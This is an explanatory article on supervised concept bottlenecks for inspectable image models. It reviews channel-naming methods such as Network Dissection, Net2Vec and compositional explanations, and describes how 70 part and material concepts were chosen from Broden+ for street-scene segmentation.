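# Supervised concept bottlenecks trained on pixel-level annotations for inspectable vision models

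## What a named channel is and why it is wanted

A supervised concept bottleneck is a narrow layer inside an image-recognition network. Its designers train each output of the layer to respond to one named visual concept, such as wheel, skin or brick, and make all later computation pass through those outputs. If the network mistakes a parked van for part of a building, an engineer can check whether the outputs for wheel and headlight were active there. The layer is trained on images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. Anyone can later use the same markings to measure whether an output responds in the right place. It is still unclear how much accuracy a network loses when it has to rely on so few concepts, and how far the names can be trusted.

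### Layers, channels and activation maps

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network turns that grid into another grid of numbers, then another, through a series of steps called layers. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) describes the data at every layer as an array of height *h*, width *w* and depth *d*. The photograph is the first such array, with *d* = 3. Deeper in the network, the grid usually gets coarser and *d* grows, often into the thousands.

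Each of the *d* slices is a channel. A channel's values at all positions form an *h* by *w* grid, called its activation map, which one can lay over the photograph like a heat map. To compute each value, the network multiplies the numbers in a small neighbourhood of the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the results. Each channel uses the same weights at every position, so a channel that responds to a wheel on the left of the picture also responds to one on the right. Maps from deep layers are coarse. In one example from Long and colleagues, a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels produces a 10 by 10 grid, so one has to enlarge such a map before comparing it with the photograph.

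Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the model's final answers match the labels on a set of example images. It does not train any single channel to match something people have a word for.

In image classification, the model's final answer is one label for the whole picture, such as "sparrow". In semantic segmentation, it is a label for every pixel, which gives a map of the scene with the road in one colour and the cars in another. To train and test a segmentation model, people have to draw the correct map by hand. A mask is the part of that map for one concept. It is the same size as the photograph and marks each pixel "yes" if it shows the concept and "no" if it doesn't.

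Street scenes are the running example here. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) drove a camera through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, deliberately avoiding bad weather, and labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail. They defined 30 classes and kept the 19 that were frequent enough to test, including road, building, person, rider and car. They split the images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (checking a model on images it has not seen) and 1,525 for testing, with labels the team keeps private. No city appears in more than one set. The bottleneck researchers Max Losch, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele chose this task because it is hard, normally takes very large models, and has an obvious use in automated driving, where people would want to inspect what the model is doing.

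### Scoring overlap

Intersection over union (IoU), the standard way to compare two regions of an image, is the number of pixels the regions share divided by the number covered by at least one of them. Suppose the mask for "wheel" covers 200 pixels, a channel is active on 300, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that share no pixels to 1 for a perfect match. Real activation maps hold graded numbers, so computing IoU this way first requires choosing a cut-off above which the channel counts as active at a pixel.

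The same arithmetic grades a segmentation model's final output. For each class, one compares the pixels that the model gave that label with the pixels that deserved it, over the whole set of images, and then averages the IoUs over the classes. The average is the task mIoU. Pixel accuracy is simpler: the share of all pixels with the right label. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model labels as class $j$, $t_i$ the total number of pixels of class $i$, and $C$ the number of classes, then

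$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad \text{task mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}.$$

Pixel accuracy and task mIoU can differ widely for the same output. If a picture has 9,500 pixels of road and 500 of a pedestrian, a model that answers "road" everywhere has a pixel accuracy of 95%. Its IoU is 0.95 for road and 0 for the pedestrian, so its task mIoU is 0.475. Real models also show this gap, though it is smaller. One network that Long and colleagues tested, on photographs in which about three quarters of the pixels were background, reached a pixel accuracy of 89.1% and a task mIoU of 59.4%.

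Pixel accuracy and task mIoU can move in opposite directions. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) trained PSPNet, a strong segmentation network, for another 10,000 steps on Cityscapes. Pixel accuracy rose from 95.2% to 95.6%, while task mIoU fell from 78.5% to 76.2%. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards correct pixels regardless of class. Task mIoU is the safer measure for judging a bottleneck, because a model that missed every cyclist could still have good pixel accuracy.

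Task mIoU also has limitations. Within a class, a large nearby car counts for far more than a small distant one, so Cordts and colleagues added a second score to correct for this. Blurring the outlines also lowers mIoU only slightly. When Long and colleagues shrank the correct label maps eightfold and enlarged them again, the result still scored 96.4%.

### Why ordinary channels are hard to read

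Named channels need a special layer because the channels of an ordinary network can't be expected to stand for one thing each. A layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) make this argument in *Net2Vec* and then measure how much sharing occurs. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and a collection of images with masks for 682 concepts. For each concept, they found the single channel whose active region best matched the masks. They then learned a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer and compared it with the single channel on new images.

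In the last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best single channel for 75.7% of the concepts when marking the right pixels, and for 88.1% when detecting whether the concept was in the picture. For some colours it was up to four times as good. The exceptions were mostly concepts with very few example images or objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. The fitting went wrong in those cases, so they are poor evidence that a single channel can cleanly encode a concept. When marking pixels, results stopped improving at about eight channels for materials and object parts, and at about 16 for whole objects.

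A single channel can also respond to several concepts. One AlexNet channel was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned for "wheel" were close to those for "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the same direction. It would be hard to tell from those channels whether the network had found a wheel or a whole bicycle. Pictures of a channel's strongest responses leave out much of this, because for many images of a concept, even the best channel for that concept never passed the cut-off.

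Models newer than AlexNet still have this problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites a comparison of nine vision and vision-language architectures which concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. Researchers call a channel that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and many of them explain such channels by superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that for large language models this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic channels alone do not prove it. Features can also end up mixed across channels when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. If a shortage of dimensions causes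 much of the mixing, narrowing a layer without also supervising what its channels represent could make it worse.

### Three goals

In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) set three goals for a layer that people can inspect: it should have as few channels as possible, each channel should correspond to one semantic concept, and the network should lose as little performance as possible. They concede that the first goal is not strictly necessary for the second. A layer could have thousands of channels that each represent one concept, but a person would still have to read thousands of maps. In their street-scene experiments, 70 concepts (59 object parts and 11 materials) replace as many as 4,096 channels.

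Each of these goals is easy to reach alone, but reaching all three at once is hard. An untouched network meets the third by definition and fails the other two. A layer with a single channel for "road" is small and readable, but useless for finding pedestrians. Meeting all three depends largely on whether a short list of concepts, chosen for the task, carries enough information for later layers.

### Names after training and names by design

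There are two ways to get a named channel. One is to train a network as usual and look for names afterwards. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) does this by comparing every channel with masks of many concepts. This does not change the network or its accuracy, but it can only find concepts that the network's channels already happen to represent. The other way is to fix the list of names first and train a layer to match it.

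*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that attributes can be read more accurately from a network built around them than from a standard one. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple model fitted on top of a network, to read 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from the internal values of a standard network that identifies 200 bird species. The probe got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks built around the same attributes. A probe can combine many channels, so naming the standard network's channels one by one would probably have produced more errors.

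Besides predicting concepts, a bottleneck makes the network compute its answer from them. A network could predict "wheel" perfectly as a side output without that prediction having any bearing on its main answer. Koh and colleagues define their models to prevent this. One function *g* turns the image *x* into concept values, a second function *f* turns those values into the answer, and the prediction *f*(*g*(*x*)) has no other access to the image. Changing a concept value may therefore change the answer. However, naming a channel sets its training target without guaranteeing what it encodes. A channel labelled "wheel" can carry information about the final answer beyond whether a wheel is present, a problem known as leakage.

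### Where the idea came from

Predicting named properties first and the answer second is older than modern neural networks. Koh and colleagues trace it to work from 2009 on recognising faces and animals. *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) described an image by the response maps of 200 ready-made object detectors, including ones for sailboats, bears, water and sky, and passed that description to a simple classifier. It classified 37.6% of a set of indoor scenes correctly, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. Networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon outperformed such systems, and people came to believe they had to choose between accuracy and readable concepts.

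The word "bottleneck" came into use for this a little later. Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, replaced the image with a caption and a list of questions and answers, and the rest of the system used only that text. Losch and colleagues (2019) built the bottleneck from channels inside a segmentation network, so every concept kept its map. The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues (2020) gave the field its usual name. They work on whole images (bird photographs and knee x-rays) and have one value per concept instead of a map.

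### Labels for images and labels for pixels

That difference comes from the labels. An image-level label records that a picture contains a wheel, while a pixel-level label records which pixels show the wheel. Koh and colleagues used image-level labels for the x-rays, with ten clinical findings per image. Their labels for the birds were coarser. If most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow that way, which would include a crow whose wings are out of sight.

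A network can predict image-level labels correctly for the wrong reason. Wheels usually appear on cars, and cars on roads, so a channel that responds to asphalt will often be right about whether a picture contains a wheel. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure in an existing concept bottleneck model trained without location labels. The model correctly predicted the inner side of a lampshade in one picture and a cat's leg in another, but the evidence for the shade peaked on the lamp's stem, and the evidence for the leg peaked on the background. Any score based on image-level labels would have counted both predictions as correct. A pixel-level mask makes the error visible, so training can penalise it.

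Pixel-level masks are slow to make. Labelling and checking one finely annotated Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average, or over 7,500 hours for the 5,000 images. The labels are consistent, though. When different people annotated the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. But the masks cover only the classes the model has to output, such as car and person, and not the wheels, windows and arms that would be useful concepts for predicting those classes. Losch and colleagues therefore had to take their concept masks from other image collections, where most pictures don't look like Cityscapes streets.

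## Finding names for the channels of an existing network

Pixel-level masks can also supply names for the channels of an already trained network, but it is less clear how well those names fit.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out the procedure that most later work builds on. They merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They then treated every channel as if it were a segmentation model for every concept. For a channel $k$, the steps are:

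1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the channel's activation map $A_k(x)$ for each image $x$.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all the maps, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks, interpolating between grid points, and mark the pixels where the value reaches $T_k$. Call the marked region $M_k(x)$.
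4. For every concept $c$, with mask $L_c(x)$, add up the overlaps and the unions over the images and divide:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

5. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the channel stays unnamed.

Bau and colleagues scored a whole layer by counting the different concepts its channels matched, which they called unique detectors. Five channels named "airplane" add only one to the count.

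Suppose the whole collection had 100,000 pixels and two concepts, wheel and road. A channel is active on 0.5% of the pixels, which is 500. Of these, 200 lie on wheels, 250 on road and 50 on neither. Wheels cover 800 pixels in total and road covers 30,000. Then

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{wheel}} = \frac{200}{500 + 800 - 200} \approx 0.18, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{road}} = \frac{250}{500 + 30{,}000 - 250} \approx 0.008.$$

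The channel gets the name "wheel", even though more of its active pixels lie on road. This is sensible because the channel covers a quarter of all wheel pixels and less than 1% of road pixels. But IoU puts large concepts at a disadvantage. If all 500 active pixels lay on road, the IoU would be only 500/30,000, or about 0.017, which is too low for the channel to get a name.

### What people made of the names

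Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's names on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Paid online raters looked at 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same channels in an earlier study. The comparison covers only channels where raters had accepted the human description as valid.

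| Layer | Channels with a valid human description | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection names judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Even in conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters rejected more than a quarter of the automatic names, not counting the 62 channels that people could not describe either. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, breaks the ratings down by type of concept. In conv5, raters accepted the automatic names most often for scenes (86%), followed by objects, parts and materials (75%). For textures, they accepted only 39% of the automatic names, against 96% of the human phrases. Some disagreements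 are hard to settle. For example, people called one conv4 channel "windows", while the procedure matched it to the texture "chequered".

The test is also lenient towards both kinds of name, because the raters saw only the strongest responses. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object to such human evaluations because the most activating images show only the extreme of a channel's behaviour and may not represent the rest.

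The concepts found in a network depend on what it was trained to do. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour channels, presumably because its input contained no colour. Networks trained on scenes had more object channels than networks trained on single objects. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of conv5 to 768 channels, many more detectors appeared and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts. One explanation they offer is that only a limited number of separate concepts help with recognising scenes. That would be mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to use a short list of concepts.

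Retraining a network often changes what its channels respond to, so anyone who updates a network has to name its channels again. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. Only 139 of the 256 channels in conv5 kept their concept, and one that had responded to white dogs ended up responding to waterfalls.

### The rotation experiment

Earlier research had found that random mixtures of a layer's channels looked as meaningful as the channels themselves. If so, naming individual channels would be arbitrary, because the mixtures could be named equally well.

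Network Dissection can test whether rotating a layer's channels makes them harder to name. For example, if a layer has one channel for wheels and one for windows, rotating it by 45 degrees replaces the values $(a, b)$ with $\left(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}\right)$. A wheel that gave (4, 0) now gives about (2.8, 2.8), and a window that gave (0, 4) now gives about (2.8, −2.8). The first new channel is equally active for both, so neither name fits it. No information is lost, because adding and subtracting the new values and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ recovers the old ones.

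Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 with a random 256-dimensional rotation matrix $Q$. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the count fell as the angle grew. So the original channels line up with human concepts much better than random directions would.

The rotation leaves the network's abilities intact. Write the network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ computes conv5 and $g$ does everything after it. Now define $g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r)$, which undoes the rotation before carrying on. Since $Q^{\mathsf T}Q$ is the identity,

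$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{\mathsf T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x)),$$

and the two networks give the same answer for every image. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated channels without being handed the inverse. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The rotated network is as accurate as the unrotated one but has only about a fifth as many named concepts, so accuracy neither produces readable channels nor requires them. Ordinary training choices can also raise accuracy while leaving fewer readable channels. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors.

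Across the networks that Bau and colleagues tested, those with more object detectors also tended to provide better features for a new task, recognising human actions. Training that produces object detectors often also produces features that work well on new tasks, but it doesn't have to.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace training's preference for individual channels to ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each channel separately and that replaces negative values with zero. If the channels are reordered or multiplied by positive numbers before ReLU, the change can be undone afterwards. This isn't true of a general rotation, so ReLU gives the individual channels a special status. When Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, whose blocks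 end without such a function, the share of readable channels did not drop. The AlexNet result therefore may not hold for newer designs.

### Weighted combinations of channels

Network Dissection starts from a channel and looks for the best concept. In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi went the other way: for each concept they learned one weight $w_k$ per channel and predicted the mask as

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

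The bracket equals 1 where channel $k$ exceeds its top-0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel is assigned to the concept if that value is above ½, that is, if the sum is positive. Suppose that for "wheel" a channel active on round things has weight 2 and a channel active on faces has weight −3. A pixel where only the first is active counts as wheel, but on a round face both are active, so the sum is −1 and the pixel is not counted. Using a single channel is the same as setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

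Fong and Vedaldi also made the comparison fairer by choosing the best single channel on one set of images and scoring it on another, whereas Bau and colleagues had used the same images for both. When marking pixels, combinations of channels matched or beat the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. This suggests that deeper layers come somewhat closer to having one channel per concept, though they don't reach it. Combinations improved the scores five- to sixfold for networks trained without human labels, and two- to fourfold for ordinary supervised networks.

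Concepts also share channels. About 15% of the channels in conv1 were each the best available match for at least 20 concepts, while many others were not the best match for any.

Single-channel names are still informative. In conv5, for 82% of the concepts, the channels that individually overlapped most with a concept also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination, so a channel named "dog" does help to find dogs. A combination captures more, but interpreting it requires reading up to 256 weights, and finding such weights does not show that the later layers combine the channels that way.

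### Names with AND, OR and NOT

A richer vocabulary can also describe a channel that responds to several things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score from Network Dissection but allowed names such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many such formulas to try them all, so they built longer formulas step by step, extending only the ten best at each length.

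Single-word names for the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes had a mean IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean to 0.099. Network Dissection had called one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that added pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts, and excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The channel evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was a misleading name.

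Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Even the meaningful channels could have odd formulas, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". This formula makes sense because all three have vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden.

A longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one, so part of the gain comes from extra flexibility. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the step-by-step search may also miss the best formula. If a channel responds to cats or car fronts, an engineer can't tell from an accurate label which of them activated it in a given picture.

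### Objections and replies

The most thorough criticism of these names is *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), which reviews the evidence that single channels stand for human concepts and finds it weak. Freiesleben notes that Bau and colleagues' threshold of 4% overlap is surprisingly low and that they never justified it. Even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 30%.

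They reply that the exact cut-off hardly matters, because raising or lowering it changes how many channels get a name in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks but doesn't help someone find out whether a particular channel detects wheels.

A better defence is that the other threshold, which keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, makes low scores partly unavoidable. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels in a collection, a channel active on 0.5% of them can't score above 0.25, even if all of those pixels belong to the concept. Zhou and colleagues kept the threshold this strict because, with a looser one, a channel for paintings and a channel for horses both matched the colour brown best. But the more specific names describe only the strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of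 neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore split each channel's activations into several ranges and searched for a label for each. Losch and colleagues designed a different score, AUiC, partly to correct for such problems.

Freiesleben also objects to how much remains unnamed. Even in ResNet, the most readable network in the study, only a small fraction of channels overlap with any concept by more than 4%, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. Yet as many as 37 channels share the name "airplane".

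Some channels go unnamed because the vocabulary lacks a suitable concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a channel for the corner of a room would have no name because Broden has no such concept, and that one for the leg of a wooden stool might overlap too little with "chair" to count. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any list of concepts and have a segmentation model draw the masks. On images that also had human masks, both kinds of mask gave similar results. For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human ones. The method makes new names much easier to try, but it can't provide a good name for a channel that mixes unrelated things, as nearly a third do by Mu and Andreas's count.

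The hardest objection to answer is that a channel may match a concept without affecting the prediction. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: it must be active when the concept is present, and removing it must take away the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection tests only the first, so a channel that is active on every wheel could pass even if it has no effect on later layers.

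Researchers have tested the second condition by switching channels off. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measures the resulting loss separately for each class, because a channel that matters a lot for one class can have almost no effect on the average over hundreds of classes. Freiesleben puts the loss at around 8% on average for a class and 50% in one extreme case, and was unimpressed by these results. He expects removing all 37 airplane channels would barely affect ResNet's ability to recognise airplanes.

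*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports larger effects from removing groups of channels. In one layer of a scene classifier, switching off 4 of 512 channels cut the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important channels cut it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but lowered accuracy over all scene classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only those 20 channels left ski resort accuracy at 77.7%.

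That is good evidence that small groups of channels have specific functions, and it casts doubt on Freiesleben's guess about airplanes. But it doesn't meet his second condition, because the 20 channels were chosen for their effect on the answer "ski resort", regardless of their names. To show that a channel named "snow" works as a snow detector, one would have to remove it and find that the prediction loses what snow contributes and little else.

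### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, now in wide use, split the image into patches and update each patch using information from all the others. Their individual channels seem to be harder to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared raw channels with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers rated a random mix of channels and features without knowing which was which. Both they and 16 people from outside the field found the features significantly more interpretable than the channels in every layer.

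A small automated test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides similar evidence. A model rated images generated to activate each of 100 random channels, scoring how clearly they showed one concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.24, and only 28% of the channels counted as successes. Some naming research has accordingly shifted from channels to other features. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) names channels in ResNets, but for CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions, it names sparse-autoencoder features.

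Still other methods name transformer channels directly. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept and an image generator draw five pictures of it, then scores the concept by how strongly the channel responds to the pictures. The language model uses the scores so far to propose another concept, for ten rounds. In one case the first proposal was "pool table", and later rounds reached "weightlifting", to which the channel responded more strongly. The method needs no masks, and on average a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from the predefined vocabulary.

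They scored the names with the test that Kopf and colleagues had designed. It generates new pictures from a name and measures how often the channel responds more strongly to them than to ordinary control images, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, LINE's names scored 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the best earlier method. On the newer DINOv3, the scores were 0.94 and 0.76. Such tests are useful because they can reveal when a method's names are poor. When Kopf and colleagues ran theirs on existing methods, one of them, MILAN, scored close to chance.

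These scores somewhat overstate how well LINE's names fit, since it searches for names whose generated pictures activate the channel, and the test then measures much the same thing. The names fit far less well on real images, where the correlation between a channel's activation and how well the image matched its name was about 0.03 for both transformers and about 0.08 for a ResNet-50. A low correlation is partly inevitable for a concept that few images contain, but a name can correctly describe pictures that activate a channel and still be a poor guide to when the channel is active on ordinary images.

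LINE also reduces each channel to one number per image, which discards the activation map. An engineer could learn that a channel responds to headlights, but not whether it was active on the headlights in a particular photograph.

### Why some researchers train the names in

Better search methods can improve the description of a channel, but they can't change what the channel responds to. The rotation experiment suggests that higher accuracy won't make channels readable either. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, and a network with readable channels gives the same answers as a copy whose channels have been mixed by rotation, so ordinary training doesn't favor the readable one. To get readable channels, the training objective has to reward readability as well as correct answers.

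Freiesleben considers it desirable in some settings, such as automated driving, to make networks rely on the features that people use. He names concept bottleneck models as one way to do this, but expects it to be hard. He cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which pushing channels to respond selectively to single classes made networks perform worse, while discouraging selectivity sometimes improved performance. Those experiments tested selectivity for output classes, not for concepts such as wheels or skin, so they don't show how a bottleneck would affect performance. He also worries that images with the concepts already labelled are not normally available, a problem that Cityscapes illustrates.

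## Choosing the concepts and the labelled images

A concept can become a channel only if someone has marked it in enough images, so choosing concepts also means choosing among existing collections of masks. Losch, Fritz and Schiele used Broden+ for their street-scene bottleneck. Broden+ is a cleaned-up version of the collection used for Network Dissection.

### Broden and Broden+

Broden combines five datasets. ADE labels scenes, objects and parts, Pascal-Context labels objects, and Pascal-Part labels parts of objects. OpenSurfaces labels materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset labels surface patterns. Bau and colleagues also generated a colour label for every pixel, using eleven colour names.

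| Category | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

These counts add up to more than Broden's 1,197 concepts, probably because a word such as "door" can name both an object and a part.

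In Broden, one pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

Each source labels only some categories, so a missing label often means that nobody checked for the concept. For example, an OpenSurfaces photograph might show a car door that has no mask. Bau and colleagues therefore scored a concept only on images with at least one label from the same category. Training needs a similar restriction, or a channel for doors will learn not to respond to unlabelled doors.

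Ten images may be enough for a rough comparison, but they are very few for training. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, built Broden+ to train a segmentation network. They required an object to appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels, a part to appear in at least 20 images, and a material to appear in at least 50. They merged materials with few examples, such as stone with concrete, and removed inconsistent objects and parts by hand. That left 335 objects, 152 parts, 26 materials, 47 textures and 365 scenes, in 57,095 images.

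The material labels still have gaps, because the OpenSurfaces annotators could leave several surfaces in a picture unmarked. Xiao and colleagues ignore unmarked pixels when training on materials. For parts, they count errors only inside the object the part belongs to, so a wheel detector gets no penalty for responding to the road next to the car.

### From 377 concepts to 70

Losch and colleagues considered only the parts and materials in Broden+, counting 351 parts and 26 materials. They counted more than twice as many parts as Xiao and colleagues, presumably because they treat a car's wheel and a bus's wheel as different parts. They picked 70 of these 377 concepts by hand.

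The main rule was to choose parts and materials of the target classes as concepts and to leave out anything on the same level as the classes. A channel called "car" would only move the segmentation task to an earlier layer. An engineer could see from it that the network had recognised a car, but not which features it had relied on. With separate channels for wheels, windows and headlights, the engineer can check each piece of evidence.

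| Belongs to | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Materials (11) | brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile, wood |
| Person (14) | head, neck, torso, back, arm, hand, leg, foot, hair, eye, eyebrow, ear, nose, mouth |
| Car (9) | window, door, wheel, headlight, taillight, mirror, roof, windshield, bumper |
| Van (6) | window, door, wheel, headlight, taillight, windshield |
| Bus (6) | window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror, roof |
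| Building (5) | window, door, roof, shop, wall |
| Train (5) | head, headlight, coach, head roof, coach roof |
| Bicycle (4) | wheel, handle, saddle, chain |
| Motorbike (3) | wheel, headlight, handle |
| Lamp (3) | arm, shade, bulb |
| Truck (2) | wheel, windshield |
| Sky (1), road (1) | cloud; crosswalk |

Their printed list has only 56 of the 59 parts, but the missing three (neck, bus roof and train coach) appear as labels in their plots of individual errors.

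They tried several list sizes. Dropping concepts such as furniture and household appliances left 162, and dropping those related to animals left 70. Still smaller lists lost very specific parts such as eyebrows. In the later journal version, Losch and colleagues name mirror, column, stairway and door as objects one might have expected on the list. Most were already there as parts of something else, and others had masks only in very different scenes. The mirrors, for example, were in indoor pictures, and a channel trained on those might not respond to a car's wing mirror.

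Deciding what is relevant took judgement. For one experiment in the journal version, the researchers extended the relevant set to 86 concepts.

The list also follows its own rule only partly. It has six separate wheel concepts and five separate headlight concepts, each tied to one kind of vehicle. A channel that responds to bus wheels but not truck wheels needs information about the whole vehicle, which later layers were supposed to recognise. Merging the parts that vehicles share would reduce the 35 vehicle parts to 16 and the whole list to 51. The later layers would then have somewhat less information for telling buses from trucks. Merging van parts with car parts should make little difference, since Cityscapes has no separate class for vans. When Losch and colleagues later labelled parts in Cityscapes pictures themselves to test their channels, they used shared labels such as "vehicle/wheel".

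The list covers the 19 classes unevenly. It includes 14 parts for people but none for fences, traffic signs, traffic lights or sidewalks. Trucks have only a wheel and a windshield, presumably because the source collections had few masks for their other parts. Road and sidewalk are especially hard to tell apart with these concepts. The only road part is the crosswalk, and the materials don't include asphalt, so later layers would have to use stone, brick and tile or the layout of the scene.

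### Other collections of labelled parts

Concept bottlenecks that classify whole images use several other collections. Yan and colleagues prepared the following six, and the counts are for their versions.

| Collection | Classes | Concepts | Training images | How it marks regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 37 kinds of object | 133 parts | 12,382 | masks |
| Pascal-Part | 12 kinds of object | 34 parts | 5,206 | masks |
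| MonuMAI | 4 architectural styles | 15 building elements | 1,058 | boxes drawn by experts |
| FunnyBirds | 50 artificial birds | 26 variants of body parts | 45,000 | exact maps from the rendering program |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 312 attributes, 278 with a region | 3,994 | points on body parts |
| CelebA | 96 combinations of facial attributes | 38 attributes, 35 with a region | 23,748 | masks of face parts |

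An unmarked part can mean different things in different collections. Pascal-Part's annotators marked every part they could see, so a part without a mask is absent. PACO-LVIS records a part as absent only where someone checked for it, and Yan and colleagues leave the unchecked cases out of both concept training and concept scores.

The regions also differ in precision. CUB marks only one point per body part, so Yan and colleagues drew squares around the points for training. Each square's side is 12% of the longer side of the bird's bounding box for an eye and 32% for a wing. These squares can guide a classifier to roughly the right region, but they don't outline a wing well enough for segmentation.

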